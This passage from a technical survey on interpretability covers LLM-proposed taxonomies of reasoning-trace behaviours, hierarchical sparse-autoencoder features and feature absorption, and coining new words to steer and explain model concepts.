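A language model can also propose categories by reading reasoning traces, without access to activations. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy (LOT). Llama-3.3-70B reads two models' traces for the same question and lists features that distinguish them. It then marks those features in traces for other questions, and a simple classifier learns to predict which model wrote each trace. When the classifier gets a new pair wrong, Llama reads that pair and proposes more features. The process normally ends after 20 consecutive rounds without a change. The reasoning models are given codenames such as "Omelet" so that Llama can't rely on prior knowledge of them.

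Across five datasets, LOT distinguished the smallest Qwen3 model from the largest with 80% to 93% accuracy, but it was less accurate for models closer in size. In the comparisons between Qwen3 models, it was on average 11.7% more accurate than a classifier built on a human-written list of behaviours, though that classifier did about as well for some pairs on one mathematics dataset.

LOT also identified habits that few researchers would have listed. Two text-only models "visualised" molecules by writing out their structural formulas. A model trained to reason about code solved 20% of its mathematics problems by writing a Python function. Another model kept rechecking whether its answer was in the required format.

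However, a habit that both models share equally doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, so LOT can leave it out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the process can also stop once it has enough features to separate the models, even if they differ in other ways. LOT therefore produces a list of differences between two models, which may not cover the main things that either one does.

Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (*TRACES*, 2026) wanted a single list of categories that would work for many models. They had GPT-4o-mini suggest tags, in any wording, for 6,897 steps from two models' traces. It produced 162 different tags for one model and 179 for the other. The researchers then merged these by hand into 13 categories, such as "Definition Recall", "Exploration" and "Verification".

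Some of the merging is hard to follow. People put "Confirmation" under verification for one model and under "Self-Talk" for the other, and "Self-Talk" also included "Plan of Action". GPT-4o-mini generated the labels, but people decided which ones meant the same thing, and that probably shaped the scheme more than the labels themselves. Models also applied the finished list differently. GPT-4o-mini was fairly consistent with itself (kappa 0.78) but agreed less with the larger GPT-4o (0.60) and with Llama-3.3-70B (0.46).

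A rough scheme can still be useful. Belkhiter and colleagues found that models mostly restate the problem and recall definitions before first reaching the right answer, then do more verifying and concluding. Stopping the reasoning trace at this shift cut token use by 20% to 50% on standard benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

These categories describe a model's behaviour, not its internals. A step that begins "Let me verify that" will probably count as verification whether the model is recomputing the result or just writing a customary phrase. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the same study, models whose traces ended correctly could already give the right answer about a third of the way through, on average. Much of the later checking may therefore not have affected the answer.

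Chen and colleagues tested whether the behaviours in a trace matter. They had four smaller Qwen3 models summarise their own traces, add or remove steps according to which behaviours were associated with correct answers, and expand the summaries again. Three models improved by 3.3% to 5.7% on a set of hard science questions. The fourth did worse than with its original traces, apparently because it summarised poorly. The content of a trace can therefore affect the answer, but this experiment doesn't identify the units responsible. Venhoff and colleagues' categories are more closely tied to the model's internals because activations determined the groups, although o4-mini named the groups from the sentences alone.

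### Features inside other features

All of these reasoning schemes are flat lists, while linguistic taxonomies often have levels. For example, the name of a month is a proper noun, which is a kind of noun. Clusters made by repeated merging form a tree, but the features of an ordinary SAE don't. Several recent methods therefore try to connect a general parent feature to more specific child features.

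Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the levels into the SAE. Each general feature has a small SAE of its own, which runs only when the general feature is active and keeps a single child. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{h} = \sum_{j} \left( z_j d_j + r_j \right)$$

where the sum covers the active general features, $z_j d_j$ is the general feature's contribution and $r_j$ is its child's. The idea is that a model represents "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In Gemma 2-2B, the method found a parent for marriage that responds to "nuptials" and to the Hindi word "Shaadi", with children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Divorce isn't a kind of marriage, so the relation is looser than the one between "corgi" and "dog".

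Other methods train the features first, then infer the hierarchy from which features are active together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for a sound hierarchy and illustrates them with a parent feature for tennis.

| Requirement | In the tennis example |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand what each feature represents |
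| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis" is more general than "tennis racket" |
| Sibling similarity | "Tennis racket" and "tennis serve" are related |
| Activation implication | When "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis" |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" is usually at least as strong as "tennis serve" |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" is active, one of its children usually is too |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" gets stronger as its active children do |

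The score for activation implication is the share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active:

$$s(p, c) = P(p \text{ active} \mid c \text{ active})$$

For example, a parent feature might respond to months and its child to March. If the child is active on 200 tokens and the parent is active on 190 of them, the score is 190/200, or 0.95. If the parent is active on 2,000 tokens in total, the reverse score is only 190/2,000, or 0.095. This low score is not a problem, because the parent should also respond to the other eleven months.

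Feature absorption can sharply lower this score. SAE training favours using few features at once, but representing "March" as "month" plus "March" takes two. If the direction for "March" also contains the general month component, one feature is enough, and the parent feature, "month", can stay inactive. The parent then responds to every month except March, and the score might fall to 10/200, or 0.05. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that doesn't activate on "Lily" because another feature already detects it. A describer could easily label that feature "female names" and miss the exception.

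Grandien and colleagues also identify a milder form, soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Suppose the child has values of 2, 5 and 8 on three texts, and the parent has values of 8, 5 and 2. The implication score is a perfect 1, but the correlation between parent and child is −1.

A high implication score can also connect unrelated features. Cao and colleagues found that a feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", was always weakly active when a feature for political words, such as "Republican" and "Democrat", was active. Based on activation alone, the political feature would count as a child of the time feature. A feature that was active on every token would count as a parent of every other feature.

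Their remedy is to train a probe that separates the child's tokens from all others, which gives a direction $d^*$ for the child's concept. The parent's direction $d_p$ and the child's direction $d_c$ must both point roughly the same way as $d^*$:

$$S(p, c) = \min\left(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

The political feature scored poorly as a child of the time feature, while two real subtypes of time scored well. Cao and colleagues designed an SAE around both conditions. It found more valid pairs in GPT-2 than earlier designs did, but many of its features were never active, and some of its pairs still failed the new condition.

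Grandien and colleagues tested six kinds of SAE against their requirements, using activations from images, so the results may not carry over to text. They connected two features only if a version of the implication score weighted by the child's strength was at least 0.9. This cutoff partly guaranteed high implication scores for the five kinds without a built-in hierarchy.

About a third of the features in an ordinary SAE, not trained for hierarchy, formed reasonable parents and children. But the strengths of parents and children were often inconsistent, and most kinds of SAE produced little beyond two levels. Only the kind that learns to reconstruct activations at several levels of sparsity at once regularly went deeper. The design by Muchane and colleagues produced a complete hierarchy because its structure requires one, but on images its child features often had no clear meaning. Soft absorption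 was common in every method for which the researchers could build a hierarchy from CLIP, an image model trained with captions.

In CLIP, they also found a parent that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, apparently because "pool" can mean a swimming pool or a form of billiards. This category comes from language, but a linguistic taxonomy would split it because dictionaries list these as separate senses of the word.

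### Coining new words

The schemes described so far all rely on existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that these words may not fit the concepts models use, because models and people may divide up the world differently. They propose coining words for machine concepts that people want to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach a model. A useful new word would be broad enough to reuse in many contexts but narrow enough to convey something precise.

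The researchers give a model a new word by adding an entry to its vocabulary and training only that entry's vector, using examples of what the word should mean. In their first experiments, one new word controlled the length of answers and another made repeated answers more varied.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), created words for behaviours such as flattery and giving wrong answers, then asked the model to define them. To check a definition, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the behaviour still appeared. Some definitions contained ordinary words that seem to people unrelated to the behaviour but have a similar effect on the model, which the paper calls machine-only synonyms.

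These synonyms illustrate the main objection to the proposal, which is that a word can control the model but explains very little if it means nothing to readers. If the word can be defined accurately in ordinary language, it is a convenient abbreviation, as "doomscrolling" is; otherwise, people would have to learn it from examples. The experiments also started with behaviours the researchers had chosen, so they are better evidence that a model can learn a word for a human concept than that people can learn a word for a machine's concept.

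People could check the second claim by taking the detection test with examples of the new word instead of a label. If they accurately sorted texts they hadn't seen, they would have learned something about the model's concept, even if they couldn't define the word.
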